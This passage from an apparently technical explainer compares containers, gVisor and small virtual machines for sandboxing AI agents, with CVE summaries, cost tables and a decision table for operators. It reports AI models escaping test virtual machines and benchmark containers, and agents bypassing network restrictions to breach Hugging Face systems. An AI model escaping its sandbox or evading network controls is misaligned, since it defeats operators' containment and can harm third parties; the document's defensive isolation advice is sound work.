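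A virtual machine removes the route that the runc flaws used, but replaces it with requests to host programs, which can mishandle paths much as runc did.

### PwnEscape and the host kernel

Some requests from a guest reach the host's kernel without passing through a file server. For example, when the guest sends a network packet, the host's network code has to process it.

Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes a flaw in that code, CVE-2026-99999, published in October 2026. A guest could make the host's kernel alter part of a packet after checking it. At first this exposed only 32 bytes of the host's memory, but the researchers later developed it into a full escape from guest to host. The flaw was in Linux's networking and not in KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines, so choosing the VMM carefully would not have fixed it.

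The team found the flaw through a challenge from Vercel, a hosting company that offered up to $1 million in total to anyone who could break its agent sandbox. The full escape that the researchers demonstrated was in their own KVM environment. Vercel rated the report critical, the only one in the program to be rated so, and Yibelo considers the challenge's goal of reaching the host met. The rating confirms that the flaw was serious for Vercel, but doesn't by itself show that anyone took over a production host or saw a customer's data.

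A more direct flaw in Firecracker let root in the guest crash it and possibly run code on the host, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). The flaw affected versions that used an optional way of connecting virtual devices, and running code also required unusual conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. AWS credits Anthropic with the report and says none of its own services were affected.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test in which an AI model escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times. When the virtual machine ran on Firecracker, the model crashed the host but did not escape. The test used a single researcher's machine, so it doesn't give a success rate, but it suggests that the number of features a virtual machine monitor offers to the guest matters a lot.

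None of these boundaries helps if the agent can do harm over the network. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026, agents bypassed the network restrictions of their test environments and then breached systems at Hugging Face. Yibelo's summary of OpenAI's account mentions no flaw in a container runtime. Vercel draws a similar lesson for its own product, which relies on both Firecracker and network controls on the host.

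### Is a hardened container enough?

"Hardened" here means a patched runtime and kernel, a non-root user, Docker's default seccomp filter or a stricter one, and a user namespace or SELinux.

One argument for such a container is that all three runc flaws are fixed, and several of the fixes also protect against leaks nobody has found yet. Hardening can also help against kernel flaws until hosts are patched. Docker advises, for example, that seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux settings can mitigate Copy Fail, the 2026 kernel flaw. Virtual machines, the alternative, also had a poor year for security. A team that updates its hosts every week and gives the container no secrets may be safer than one that shares its home directory with an outdated virtual machine product.

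Every process in a container can make requests to the host's kernel, which is very large. The gVisor project describes the workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". The kernel also needs constant patching. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*, kept for the university's administrators, lists Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Dirty Decrypt, PinTheft and CIFSwitch among others. E2B, which sells sandboxes and so has an interest in the answer, suggests asking any provider that uses containers how long its kernels stayed unpatched and whether one customer could have altered another's cached files during that time.

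Agents have also become good at exploiting known weaknesses. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 deliberately weakened container setups that includes known runtime flaws. The best models at first escaped in about half of their attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, later escaped from every setup at least once.

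An operator can no longer count on an unpatched flaw being too difficult for the agent to exploit. The result doesn't show that a model can escape a patched, well-configured container, because the researchers had added a weakness to each of these setups. Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor, the software layer that separates virtual machines, as a bare minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

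The same tracker lists Januscape, a flaw that let a guest escape through KVM, so operators who use virtual machines still have to patch the host's kernel. But most of the Linux flaws on that list would give an agent in a virtual machine control of only the guest. To reach the host, the agent would need a second flaw in the VMM, a host program or the host's kernel. The two Firecracker and Kata escapes that begin with root in the guest are examples of such flaws, so operators still need to guard against this second step.

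The stronger argument for a separate kernel is that the operator can remove more of the possible escape routes. A container always needs the host's kernel, but a virtual machine can run without a shared folder or a socket connection to the host. A separate kernel is the better default for an agent that reads untrusted pages or installs packages on a machine with anything worth stealing. A hardened container is reasonable for trusted code, or for a machine that holds nothing worth stealing and that the operator will delete afterwards.

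### What each choice costs

| | Hardened container | gVisor | Small virtual machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up | About 14 ms with runc on Sarai's laptop | No guest kernel to boot | About 125 ms with Firecracker, up to seconds with others |
| Memory | Little beyond the program itself | Adds the Sentry and gofer, but can return unused memory | Under 5 MB for Firecracker, plus a guest kernel and memory set aside for the guest |
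| Graphics card | Uses the host's driver directly | Only what gVisor supports of the driver | The VMM has to pass the card through, and not all can |
| Upkeep | Host kernel, runtime and security settings | Host kernel and gVisor, plus checks that software runs | Host kernel, guest kernel, VMM and any file server |

The Firecracker figures come from Docker, which warns that they don't apply to its own VMM. They were also measured on a different machine from the runc figure, so the comparison is rough. If a harness created a new sandbox for each of 500 commands, starting the sandboxes would take about 7 seconds in total with runc and about a minute with Firecracker. With one sandbox per task, the difference is a fraction of a second, so start-up time is a poor reason to choose a container.

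Memory matters more to an operator who runs hundreds of agents on one machine. gVisor's developers see memory use as an advantage over virtual machines, because the Sentry can take and release memory as an ordinary program does. But some software may not run in gVisor, because programs can't use kernel features that gVisor hasn't reimplemented. File-heavy work, such as building a large project, is also slower.

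The available hardware can also limit the choice. Small virtual machines need processor support for virtualization, which many rented cloud machines don't provide. gVisor's default mode works without it.

Strong isolation is harder to maintain when a sandbox needs a graphics card. A container sends requests to the host's driver, so the agent can reach bugs in that driver. gVisor includes a package that supports Nvidia's driver, but it has to keep up with changes to the driver's interface, and it still exposes part of the driver to the sandbox. The operator can often avoid the problem by running the model elsewhere, because an agent that only calls a model over the network doesn't need a graphics card in its sandbox.

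The test by Trail of Bits led to a recommendation that operators use a distribution that delivers upstream fixes quickly. An older distribution may lack fixes that its maintainers never recognised as security fixes. The recommendation applies to all three designs.

### What agent products use

Commercial services have mostly moved away from sharing a kernel. Marchand and colleagues note that the largest providers typically use gVisor or small virtual machines such as Firecracker's, while much open-source agent software and many tools on developers' own machines use ordinary Docker containers. Inspect, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent all offer Docker.

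Vercel runs each sandbox in a container inside a separate Firecracker virtual machine, on physical servers rented from AWS, according to IT Brief New Zealand. An agent that escaped the container through a runtime flaw would still be inside the virtual machine. Google uses gVisor for some of its own services and offers it to customers of its Kubernetes service.

Even Docker, which is known for containers, built Docker Sandboxes on virtual machines. It concluded that a container sharing the host's kernel can't safely isolate software that needs its own Docker daemon, as many coding agents do. Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude Cowork. Both products run on users' own computers, where people want the agent to work on their files, and both had escapes in 2026 that involved access to a shared folder.

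### A decision table

An operator can choose based on what an escaped process would find on the host and who controls the code in the sandbox. Code that an agent writes after reading untrusted pages belongs in the last column, because a stranger may have influenced it.

| What the host holds | People the operator trusts control the code | An agent controls it, using only trusted material | A stranger may control it |
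| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing of value, and the operator deletes the machine after the task | Patched container | Hardened container | Hardened container, with the network restricted |
| One developer's files and login keys | Patched container | Hardened container or gVisor, with only the project folder mounted | Virtual machine, with files copied in and no shared folder |
| Production passwords or several customers' data | Hardened container | gVisor or a virtual machine for each customer | Virtual machine for each customer, with a hardened container inside and network controls on the host |
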